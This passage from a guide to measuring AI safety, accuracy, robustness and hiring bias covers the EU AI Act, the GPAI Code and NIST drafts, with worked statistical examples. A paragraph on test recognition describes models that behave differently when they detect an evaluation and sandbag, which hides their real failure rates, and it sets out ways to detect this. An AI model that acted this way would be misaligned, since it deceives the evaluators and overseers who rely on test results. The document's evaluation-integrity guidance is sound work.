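For a fall from 0.40 to 0.20 percent, n is about 11,700 prompts per version. With 3,000 prompts per version, the test had about a 29 percent chance of detecting a real halving. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, automates such calculations and can replace the formula with a simulation when the same items are hard for both models.

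Giving both versions the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive, because neither version gets harder prompts than the other. Only the prompts on which their results differ count. If the new version's 6 failures are all among the old version's 12, the update fixed 6 prompts and broke none. Six coin tosses all land the same way about 3 percent of the time, so this result is significant. If none of the failures overlap, the update fixed 12 prompts and broke 6, and the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is again 24 percent. The totals are the same in both cases, so the company has to keep the result for each prompt to tell them apart.

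A team can check the whole procedure by testing the old version against itself, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does. There is no real difference in this case, so if the procedure often reports one, its standard errors are too small.

Testing many categories makes false alarms more likely. If nothing has changed and the company runs 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20). Holm's method, one of two corrections in *evalci*, requires stronger evidence. With 20 comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.25 percent for that result to count as significant. The correction only works if the company includes every comparison it made.

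Two versions of a model can differ in safety even when a test finds no significant difference between them. This matters for the Code's "similarly safe or safer" exemption, which allows only "a negligible margin of error" when a company compares its model's benchmark scores with the reference model's. On a benchmark of 20 hacking tasks, a rise from 4 completed tasks to 7 would not be significant, so a company could make almost any model look similar by using small tests. To prevent this, the Code requires a safety margin wide enough to account for measurement error. A sound way to meet that requirement is an equivalence test, in which the company decides in advance how large an increase it could accept and then shows that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies below that limit.

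### NIST AI 800-3: two meanings of accuracy

In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities that evaluators often confuse. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test, while *generalised accuracy* is its performance on all the similar questions the test could have included.

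The uncertainty in a safety test result depends on whether the claim is about the prompts tested or about similar prompts. Suppose an assistant always fails on 3 of 300 prompts and never on the other 297. Its failure rate on those 300 prompts is exactly 1 percent, with no sampling error. Its rate on similar prompts could plausibly be from 0.34 to 2.9 percent, and running the same 300 again would not narrow that range. A company can use the exact rate to check that a patch works against a fixed list of known jailbreaks, but it needs the range to make a claim about what users will encounter.

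To estimate generalised accuracy, the researchers recommend a *generalised linear mixed model*, a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form, it looks like this:

log(P / (1 − P)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

P is the probability of a correct answer. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance on one of difficulty 3. The method treats the benchmark questions as a random sample from a larger population, usually with normally distributed difficulties, and estimates from the results how widely those difficulties vary. The generalised accuracy is the average of P over that population.

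The researchers tried this on 22 leading language models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the study, the methods gave similar accuracy figures on GPQA-Diamond but very different intervals. The usual approach divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, this made the intervals wider than they should have been. For generalised accuracy the intervals were valid, but the researchers could narrow them by running each question several times, and the mixed model narrowed them further. (Repeats help when a model's answers to the same question vary. They cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.)

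Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer could therefore correctly report that its new model did better on a test without having good evidence that it would do better on similar questions.

The method also shows where the variation comes from. A set of models averaged about 83 percent on both "Penguins in a Table", which consists of word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which tests logical arguments. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on the penguin task than on Formal Fallacies, but their performance varied more from one question to the next. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. The same may be true of the "easy" and "hard" labels that safety teams give their own attack prompts.

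The mixed model is less proven for harmful content rates, because all three benchmarks measure capability, where models produce plenty of both right and wrong answers. When an assistant fails on 12 of 3,000 prompts, the other 2,988 give little information about how difficulty varies, so the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison* notes another weakness: such models use one average figure for clustering even if some clusters are much more repetitive than others. It suggests comparing the result with Miller's formula, which doesn't need that assumption. A company with few failures could reasonably use the simpler method and report the wider interval.

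### The draft AI 800-2 and its critics

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also drafted voluntary guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The guidance covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

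As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have finalised AI 800-2. *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators published in July by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still builds on the January draft. The network's members include the EU, the UK and the US. In November NIST assigned a related draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), the number SP 2400-801 in a new series, so the final version of AI 800-2 may also have a different number. Contracts that refer to the guidance should give the date of the draft.

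The initial public draft of NIST AI 800-2 names two sources of random variation: a model's answers change from run to run, and the evaluator could have chosen different questions. It also warns that the analysis may not account for the effects of prompt format or the test environment. The draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University argued in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that repeated runs should be a basic requirement.

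One study tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Models had become much more accurate between early 2024 and late 2025 but only slightly more reliable. Of two models with the same accuracy, one might fail on the same tasks every time, which lets a company target its fixes, while the other fails on different tasks in each run. The researchers asked for reports to include the variation between runs, the worst outcomes and the severity of failures.

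The proposal to run each prompt several times suits safety tests, in which an average can hide a single disastrous output. But on a fixed budget, five runs per prompt allow only a fifth as many prompts, which makes the estimate of the overall rate less precise. A company can avoid most of this loss by running every prompt once, then repeating only a random subset and any prompts that fail.

Eighteen civil society groups raised a more basic objection in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Alliance had tested whether language models steer homebuyers by race when recommending houses. It concluded that the most important decision is what to measure, and that a competent test designed without guidance on civil rights can still overlook the most serious harms. The groups asked NIST to make testing for discrimination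 an explicit objective in fields such as housing and lending. The Alliance also found that people checking the raw data caught invented facts and faulty prompt templates that its automated scoring had missed.

### Errors that no interval captures

NFHA's faulty templates are an example of systematic error, which pushes every result in the same direction. A confidence interval does not account for this error. Adding prompts narrows the interval but does not reduce the error, so a large test can produce a narrow interval around a wrong value.

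The interval applies only to requests like those in the test. If the test prompts are all in formal English but users write in slang or other languages, the true rate in use may lie far outside the interval. NIST gives a related example of evaluators who measure accuracy at answering maths problems but claim to have measured mathematical reasoning.

A test can underestimate a dangerous capability if elicitation is weak, for example because the testers used a poor prompt or gave the model too few tools. Suppose a model completes 10 of 200 hacking tasks, with an interval of about 3 to 9 percent. A better team might get it to complete 60 percent. The interval is correct for the weak set-up, but it is useless for judging how dangerous the model is. The Code therefore requires state-of-the-art elicitation and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower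 the score.

**Contaminated test data.** If a model's training data included the test questions, it will score higher on them than on new ones. In a safety test, the model may have learned to refuse those exact prompts while still answering similar requests. Developers can keep test data separate from training data and put a unique marker in test files to make them easy to filter out. Evaluators can also keep the questions private. In 2026, NIST started a voluntary evaluation programme that uses test data developers have not seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, which are based on a small number of datasets.

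**Test recognition.** A model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. In their 2026 safety documents, developers reported signs that some of their newest models recognise evaluations. If a model recognises 80 percent of the test prompts and never fails on them, but fails on 2 percent of the rest, its measured failure rate is 0.4 percent, the same as the chat assistant's, although users would face a rate of 2 percent. Testing 300,000 prompts would narrow the interval around 0.4 percent without correcting this error.

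The Code's list of possible sources of systemic risk includes a model's ability to know whether it is being evaluated. The Code also requires signatories to minimise the risk of deception during tests, including *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its real ability. A company can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test, though a model may react to being tested without mentioning it. The company can also make test prompts harder to tell from real traffic and see whether the failure rate rises, or compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in live use after release.

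The safety margin has to cover these errors as well as sampling error. Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous to release without extra safeguards if it can complete 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks. Its new model completes 84 of 200, or 42 percent, with an interval of 35 to 49 percent. Sampling error alone takes up nearly all of the margin. If better tools raised the scores of the company's earlier models by 10 points after release, the new model could well reach 52 percent, or 59 percent at the upper end of the interval. The company would then have little basis for treating the model as below the limit.

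### Reporting a rate

A reader needs the count, the interval and the conditions of the test, together with the main errors that the interval leaves out. For the chat assistant, a company could write:

> We tested version 4.2 on 3,000 different prompts drawn at random from everyday requests in October 2026, with one output per prompt and all standard safeguards on. Reviewers confirmed 12 outputs as harmful under grading rule 3 (0.40 percent; 95 percent Wilson interval 0.23 to 0.70 percent). These figures do not account for failures the grader missed or for different behaviour outside the test.

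## Testing and declaring accuracy and robustness

Under Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act, providers design the tests that produce the accuracy and robustness figures in a high-risk system's instructions for use. Neither article sets a minimum level for any kind of system, so providers also choose the metrics and the pass marks.

### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 1 of the EU AI Act's *Article 15* requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. A good test result before launch is therefore not enough if a later update makes the system worse. Under *Recital 74*, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. An error rate that is tolerable in a tool that sorts CVs for a recruiter to read may be too high in one that rejects applicants automatically.

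The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy broadly, as a system's capability to perform the task for which it was designed. The share of correct answers is only one way to measure this capability.

Article 15(2) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 15(3) requires providers to declare the accuracy metrics and levels in the instructions for use.

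Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those caused by interaction with people or other systems. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to them, and providers can use backups or fail-safe plans. For example, a credit-scoring product that reads applicants' payslips could send any page it can't read reliably to a member of staff. Taken alone, "as resilient as possible" is stricter than "appropriate", but Article 8 applies all of these requirements in light of the intended purpose and the state of the art. An authority will probably ask whether the provider followed good practice for that kind of product, not whether it took every imaginable measure.

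The same paragraph covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring tool that is biased against one group. If the provider retrains the tool on hiring decisions it influenced, the bias can grow. Providers must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible.

Paragraph 5 covers attacks by outsiders. Where appropriate, providers need measures against data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model poisoning (tampering with a pre-trained component), adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a mistake) and attacks on confidentiality. As an adversarial example, a loan applicant might add faint marks to a payslip that make the system read €2,400 as €24,000. If the system contains a language model, the provider also has to consider jailbreaks.

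### Setting the pass mark before the test

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. The Act doesn't define a probabilistic threshold. A sensible reading is that the pass mark should be a rate and should allow for sampling error.

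The provider can work out an accuracy threshold from the harm that errors cause. Suppose that one misread payslip in 20 leads a lender to refuse a loan wrongly. At 80 percent accuracy, the system misreads 20 percent of payslips, so the lender wrongly refuses 1 percent of applicants. If the provider decides that 1 percent is the most it can justify, its threshold is 80 percent. Someone who thinks 1 percent is far too high can see which judgement they disagree with.

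As with a grading rule, the provider should record the threshold, the reasoning and the date before anyone sees the results.

The same tests should show whether the provider's safeguards work. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, providers should use suitable metrics and thresholds to show that their risk measures are effective. For the payslip reader, this means testing the referral to staff as well as the reading. If the system assigns high confidence to most of the payslips it misreads, the referral will catch few of its errors.

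### Designing a robustness test

A provider cannot test a system under every possible condition, so it has to narrow the question. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) splits the question into "robustness of what", the performance that must stay stable, and "robustness to what", the changes the system must withstand. Both depend on where people will use the system.

A provider can therefore design the test in this order:

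1. State which performance must hold, with a metric that reflects the cost of each kind of error. In a video filter for children, showing a harmful video is worse than hiding a harmless one, so the key figure is the share of permitted videos that really are safe.
2. List the changes that could plausibly affect performance. Some are natural, such as blur or a new group of users, and others are deliberate attacks.
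3. Describe the setting, including the equipment, the users and the people who check the output.
4. Measure performance under normal conditions, and decide how large a drop is tolerable.
5. Choose tests that produce the listed changes, and run them.

The use case, the data and the model determine which changes matter. The use case covers the task and its surroundings, such as the type of scanner in a hospital. The type of data determines what a disturbance looks like, for example blur in an image or a typing error in a text. Different model designs are vulnerable to different disturbances. Tamponi and colleagues give the example of batch normalisation, a common training technique that can improve accuracy but makes some models more vulnerable to attack. A provider that changes its training method therefore needs to repeat the robustness tests even if accuracy has gone up.

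Two published studies used very different tests on systems that detect disease in medical images, although both systems use the same general type of neural network. The first system identifies kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths. The second looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones to see whether it still worked on a different population.

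Both teams measured how well the system separated diseased from healthy images before and after the change. If they had swapped tests, each could have reported a robust system without examining the problem it was most worried about. But the comparison doesn't show that one kind of test is enough. A hospital that buys the kidney system will also want to know whether it works on slides from its own laboratory.

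Some tests don't require knowing the correct answer for each input. In *metamorphic testing*, the tester changes an input in a way that should leave the output the same, such as rotating a payslip by two degrees. If the reading changes, at least one of the two readings is wrong. This lets a provider test many more documents than its staff could check by hand, but it misses errors that are the same in both readings.

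### An example with scanned documents

Suppose the provider of the payslip reader tests it on 2,000 clean scans and 1,000 poor ones. The provider counts a document as correct only if the system makes no errors in the fields used in the credit score. The system gets 94 percent of the clean scans right and 86 percent of the poor ones. The clean scans are all of printed payslips, while 100 of the poor ones are of handwritten payslips.

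| Documents | Correct | Accuracy | 95 percent Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scans, all printed | 1,880 of 2,000 | 94.0 percent | 92.9 to 95.0 percent |
| Poor scans, all | 860 of 1,000 | 86.0 percent | 83.7 to 88.0 percent |
| Poor scans, printed | 810 of 900 | 90.0 percent | 87.9 to 91.8 percent |
| Poor scans, handwritten | 50 of 100 | 50.0 percent | 40.4 to 59.6 percent |
| All documents | 2,740 of 3,000 | 91.3 percent | 90.3 to 92.3 percent |

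Accuracy falls from 94 percent on clean scans to 86 percent on poor ones, an absolute drop of 8 percentage points and a relative drop of about 8.5 percent (8 / 94). The error rate rises from 6 to 14 percent, so the system makes about 2.3 times as many mistakes. The last figure is the most useful to a lender, whose staff have to deal with the mistakes.

The system does worst on handwritten payslips, misreading half of them. The overall accuracy of 91.3 percent does not show this, because handwritten payslips make up only a thirtieth of the test. If the system had misread all 100, overall accuracy would still have been 89.7 percent. A lender whose customers mostly have handwritten payslips could buy the product because of its overall accuracy and then find that it misreads half of those payslips.

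The 8-point drop is also a poor measure of the effect of scan quality. Accuracy on printed payslips falls by only 4 points, from 94 to 90 percent. The other 4 points come from the handwritten documents, which were absent from the clean set. The provider can't yet tell whether the handwriting or the scanning causes those failures, so it should test clean scans of handwritten payslips too. For printed payslips, the best comparison would use clean and poor scans of the same documents.

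Suppose the provider decided in advance that the lower end of the interval must be at least 80 percent for every type of document. The system meets that threshold for printed payslips but not for handwritten ones. The provider can improve the system, or it can exclude handwritten payslips from the intended purpose and make the product send them to staff. If it excludes them, it would also need to test whether the product recognises handwriting reliably.

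The rule also has to specify whether the threshold applies to the measured rate or to the lower end of the interval. With a threshold of 85 percent for all poor scans, the measured rate of 86 percent would pass but the lower end, 83.7 percent, would fail. If the measured rate stayed at 86 percent, the provider would need about 4,900 poor scans to raise the lower end to 85 percent.

### What to declare

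According to Recital 74, the declaration should be easy to understand and free of misleading statements. For the payslip reader, the provider could write:

> Version 2.3 reads printed payslips for credit scoring. In September 2026 we tested it on 3,000 payslips in French and German from six lenders. We have not tested payslips in other languages. We count a payslip as correct only if the system reads every field used in the score correctly. For printed payslips, it read 94.0 percent of clean scans correctly (1,880 of 2,000; 95 percent interval 92.9 to 95.0) and 90.0 percent of scans that were blurred, creased or in shadow (810 of 900; 87.9 to 91.8). For handwritten payslips, all of them poor scans, it read 50 percent correctly (50 of 100; 40 to 60). This is below our minimum of 80 percent, so lenders should not use the system for handwritten payslips and should have a member of staff read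 them. Security testers also made small alterations to 500 printed payslips to change the income that the system read, and succeeded with 15 (3 percent). Lenders should therefore check the income against another source before approving a loan.

This declaration leaves out overall accuracy because that figure depends on the mix of documents in the test, and each lender has a different mix. A lender can calculate its own figure by weighting the separate rates by its own mix. If 60 percent of its payslips are clean printed scans and 40 percent are poor printed ones, it can expect accuracy of about 92.4 percent (0.6 × 94 + 0.4 × 90).

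### The state of the European standards

Harmonised standards are supposed to tell providers how to do all this. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to produce them by 31 August 2025 in ten areas, including accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They missed the deadline. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) assigned a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, aiming to make the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

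They have not met that target for accuracy or robustness. In February 2026 the two subjects still shared one draft, prEN 18229-2, which was about to go to the Commission for review, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The committee has since split them into Parts 4 and 5 of the same series. A project entry from the German standards body DIN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for the accuracy part. DIN gives the same date for the robustness part and lists no draft of either.

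Part 2 now covers transparency, but DIN still lists it under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", with a draft due in January 2027. A provider that orders that draft to find accuracy requirements will probably get the wrong document.

| Document | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In the Official Journal, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management, including Article 9 | Public enquiry until the end of July 2026 |
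| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Separate project since August 2026 |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Separate project since August 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development, July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Evaluating the accuracy of computer vision | In development, July 2026 |

The entries for cybersecurity and computer vision come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities.

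EN 18286 gives some idea of how long the rest could take. It failed its first vote in January 2026 and attracted 1,288 comments. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October, almost nine months after the enquiry closed. At that pace, the enquiries on accuracy and robustness would have to close by mid-March 2027 for the standards to be in force when the first high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027. The enquiry on risk management lasted up to three months, so these two would need to open around the turn of the year. Providers should plan for the standards to be late.

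The standards are unlikely to set a general minimum for accuracy. The European Commission asked for rules requiring providers to select, declare and reliably measure their own metrics and levels. It also asked for metrics and "suitably defined levels" for certain types of system, but only "where justified". For robustness and cybersecurity, it asked only for standards that cover everything in paragraphs 4 and 5. The JRC doubted that standards could prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy part as not specific to any sector, and a single limit is unlikely to suit both exam scoring and credit scoring.

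More specific documents may at least settle which metrics to use. The computer vision standard would be relevant to a system that reads scans, and ISO/IEC 23282, a related document on language processing, includes requirements for applying the metrics it describes. Tamponi and colleagues want to go further, with standards for each sector and a public collection of recommended tests that providers can help update. The JRC prefers a small number of general standards, with sector-specific additions where necessary. General standards are quicker to write and easier to maintain, but an agreed set of scan defects would be more informative to a provider of document readers than another definition of robustness.

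Outsiders have little influence over this choice because the drafting is confidential. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### International standards and the NIST framework

Until the European standards are available, providers can use documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 gives an overview of metrics for classification tasks, such as sorting applicants into accepted and rejected. A revision in development will add other tasks, including recommendation.

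The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, which Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) lists as adopted in Europe in December 2023, surveys existing methods in three categories. Statistical methods measure the drop in performance, as the payslip test does. Formal methods prove mathematically that certain changes cannot alter the result. Empirical methods rely on experiments and expert judgement. Part 2 explains how to use formal methods, and Part 3 covers statistical ones. A formal proof is stronger evidence than a sample, but it depends on restrictive assumptions. A provider might prove that slight changes in brightness never alter the digit its system reads, but that proof would not cover creased paper.

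The series covers only neural networks, so it doesn't apply to a credit score built from decision trees. Providers that follow these documents still lack a presumption of conformity. Part 1 could never give one, because it is a survey and contains no requirements.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework also covers accuracy and robustness. Under Measure 2.3, organisations measure performance in conditions similar to deployment and document the results. Under Measure 2.5, they demonstrate that the system is valid and reliable, and record how far the results apply beyond the conditions of development. Measure 2.7 covers attacks, including jailbreaks. NIST describes robustness as maintaining performance under "a variety of circumstances", which is more realistic than the ISO/IEC definition's "any circumstances". One set of tests could serve both NIST and Article 15, but only the EU law obliges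 the provider to give customers the results.

### Judging a declaration

A poor declaration for the payslip reader might read: "The system achieves up to 94 percent accuracy under normal conditions and is robust to variations in scan quality." This may be defensible, but a lender could not use it, because "up to" gives only the best result, "normal" is undefined, and it is unclear what the system got right 94 percent of the time. If the figure refers to single fields, and each payslip has ten fields with independent errors, only about 54 percent of payslips are entirely correct (0.94^10).

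A useful declaration helps the deployer make decisions, such as which documents to give to staff. It also states how many cases the system did not process. A lender's payslip-reading software can have excellent accuracy on the payslips it processes if it leaves the hardest fifth to staff.

Deployers can check the declared figures on a small sample of their own. If the declared accuracy for poor printed scans is 90 percent, a lender that checks 200 such scans should find about 20 errors, and anything from 12 to 28 would be unsurprising. If it finds 40, either its documents differ from those in the provider's test or the declaration is wrong. Either way, it should ask the provider before relying on the system.

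An auditor with access to the technical file should also check that the provider set its thresholds before the date of the first test log, and that the version tested is the version on sale. The auditor should then compare the declaration with all the signed test reports. If the provider tested eight document types and declared results for five, the auditor needs to see the results for the other three.

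## Assessing bias between groups

An overall accuracy figure can hide failures on groups of people, just as the payslip reader's hid its failures on handwritten documents. Failures on groups are harder to find because a CV rarely states the applicant's ethnic origin, whereas handwriting is visible on the payslip itself.

### The duty to look for bias, and the data it needs

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for bias, and to detect, prevent and correct it. The duty covers biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Article 10 sets no maximum difference between groups. If a provider builds a system without training a model, only the test data has to meet these requirements. The duty starts at the same time as the other high-risk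 rules, which is December 2027 for hiring tools.

To compare groups, a provider has to know who belongs to which. EU data protection law generally forbids companies to process *special categories* of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. A provider that simply obeyed this ban would never find out how its system treats ethnic minorities. (Sex and age are not special categories, so companies can compare men with women under the ordinary data protection rules.)

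The original Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, in exceptional cases, to process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. According to Recital 9, a deployer's own actions can cause bias, and bias also matters in tools such as those that score applications for public permits. The recital also makes the permission available before the high-risk duties begin, so that providers can prepare. Article 4a does not require the newly covered companies to look for bias.

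The processing must be strictly necessary, and the company must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
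- Its records explain why the processing was necessary and why other data would not do.

Taken literally, the fourth condition stops an employer from sending its applicants' ethnic origin to the maker of its hiring tool or to an outside auditor. The employer could instead run the comparison itself and pass on only the totals for each group. It should keep those totals after deleting the personal data, or it will have nothing to compare the next test with.

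### Selection rates, error rates and calibration

The simplest fairness measure needs only each applicant's group and outcome:

selection rate = applicants selected / all applicants in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most selected group

Error rates also take account of who was suitable for the job:

false positive rate = unsuitable applicants selected / all unsuitable applicants

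false negative rate = suitable applicants rejected / all suitable applicants

The assessor calculates both rates for each group and reports the differences between groups.

*Calibration by group* is a test of scores. If a tool gives applicants a 70 percent chance of being suitable, about 70 percent of them should turn out to be suitable in every group:

P(suitable | score s, group A) = P(suitable | score s, group B) = s

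For a tool that outputs only yes or no, the closest equivalent is that the people it selects are equally likely to be suitable, whatever their group.

Error rates and calibration are hard to measure in hiring, because an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Recruiters can assess a random sample of rejected applicants without seeing the tool's output, though their judgement may be biased too. The impact ratio avoids this problem, which probably helps explain why hiring rules rely on it.

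These measures conflict when the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of suitable applicants. For example, groups A and B might each have 100 applicants, with 50 suitable applicants in group A and 20 in group B. In group A, the tool selects 40 of the suitable applicants and 10 of the unsuitable ones. Its selection rate is therefore 50 percent, its false positive rate is 20 percent, and 80 percent of the applicants it selects are suitable. The table shows three ways the tool could treat group B. In each case it selects 16 of the 20 suitable applicants, so the false negative rate is 20 percent in both groups.

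| Measure made equal to group A's | Group B applicants selected | Impact ratio | False positive rate in group B | Share of those selected who are suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 32 | 0.64 | 20 percent | 50 percent |
| Share of those selected who are suitable | 20 | 0.40 | 5 percent | 80 percent |
| Selection rate | 50 | 1.00 | 42.5 percent | 32 percent |

Better engineering can shrink these gaps but cannot remove the conflict unless the tool becomes perfect. If p is the base rate and V is the share of selected applicants who are suitable, then:

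false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − V) / V × (1 − false negative rate)

Suppose a tool has the same positive predictive value (the share of selected applicants who are suitable) and the same false negative rate for two groups. If the groups have different base rates, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never selects an unsuitable applicant.

A provider therefore has to choose which measure matters most for its product and explain why. It should also ask where the base rates came from. If "suitable" means that past managers gave someone a good rating, and those managers underrated group B, a tool perfectly calibrated to their ratings will underrate group B too.

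### A hiring example

A company's screening tool selects 60 of 120 applicants from one group (50 percent) and 21 of 60 from another (35 percent). The impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70.

This is below the 0.8 threshold of the US *four-fifths rule*. Federal enforcement agencies have generally treated a ratio under that threshold as evidence that a practice disadvantages a group, but the rule is not the legal test for discrimination. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

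With so few applicants, the ratio is also very uncertain. The usual 95 percent interval for a ratio of two rates uses natural logarithms:

ln(ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/21 − 1/60 + 1/60 − 1/120)

Converting this back gives an interval from about 0.47 to 1.03. The tool may select the second group at less than half the first group's rate, or at the same rate. Three more selections from the second group would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.80. The company can't conclude from this evidence whether the tool discriminates.

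A large employer can have the opposite problem. If its tool selects 5,000 of 10,000 applicants from one group and 4,250 of 10,000 from another, the ratio of 0.85 satisfies the four-fifths rule. But the interval is 0.82 to 0.88, so the difference is almost certainly real, and the second group received 750 fewer places.

Back at the smaller company, a responsible assessor would first separate the results by job. The 180 people might have applied for two jobs:

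| Job | First group selected | Second group selected |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 80 (62.5 percent) | 10 of 16 (62.5 percent) |
| Office | 10 of 40 (25 percent) | 11 of 44 (25 percent) |
| Both | 60 of 120 (50 percent) | 21 of 60 (35 percent) |

Here the tool selects both groups at the same rate for each job, and the overall gap exists because most of the second group applied for the job that is harder to get. The assessor would then want to know why, because if the company's advertisements or job recommendations steered them towards that job, the bias is in that earlier step.

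If the gap remains within each job, the assessor should find out which criteria cause it and whether those criteria predict good work. A tool that marks applicants down for career breaks might disadvantage one group without helping the company choose better staff. The company can test a version without that criterion and compare the people each version selects.

The company should also collect more data. With four times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval for the ratio would narrow to 0.58 to 0.85, which would rule out parity. Showing that the ratio is below 0.8 would take about 8.5 times the current number of applicants. In the meantime, recruiters should review samples of rejected applicants from both groups. If the gap is real, it accounts for about 9 rejections in every 60 applicants from the second group.

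The company should not select three more people from the second group just to reach 0.80. This would improve the figure but leave the faulty criterion in place. It would also mean treating applicants differently because of their group, which may be unlawful.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish impact ratios but sets no minimum ratio. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, employers may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool in the city without a bias audit and notices to the people it assesses. An independent auditor must carry out the audit every year, and the employer must post a summary online. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*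 (2026).

The audit covers sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.30 can publish the result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination claim.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. But if an employer interviews only the top 5 percent, two groups could have equal shares above the median while one of them gets hardly any interviews.

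The city keeps no public register of audits, so researchers have had to search employers' websites. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The employers that hadn't posted an audit were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if an employer relies entirely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet these conditions, and outsiders can't see how they use the tool.

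Gerchick and colleagues searched for 18 months and found 116 audits, in 44 reports that 31 organisations had posted by early November 2024. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had one. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96 percent of individual ratios were above 0.8. The two results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit contained 20 independent ratios, each with a 4 percent chance of falling below 0.8, there would be a 56 percent chance that at least one did.

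The published ratios are often unreliable. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the missing applicants belonged to one group:

lowest selection rate = selected / (applicants + missing)

highest selection rate = (selected + missing) / (applicants + missing)

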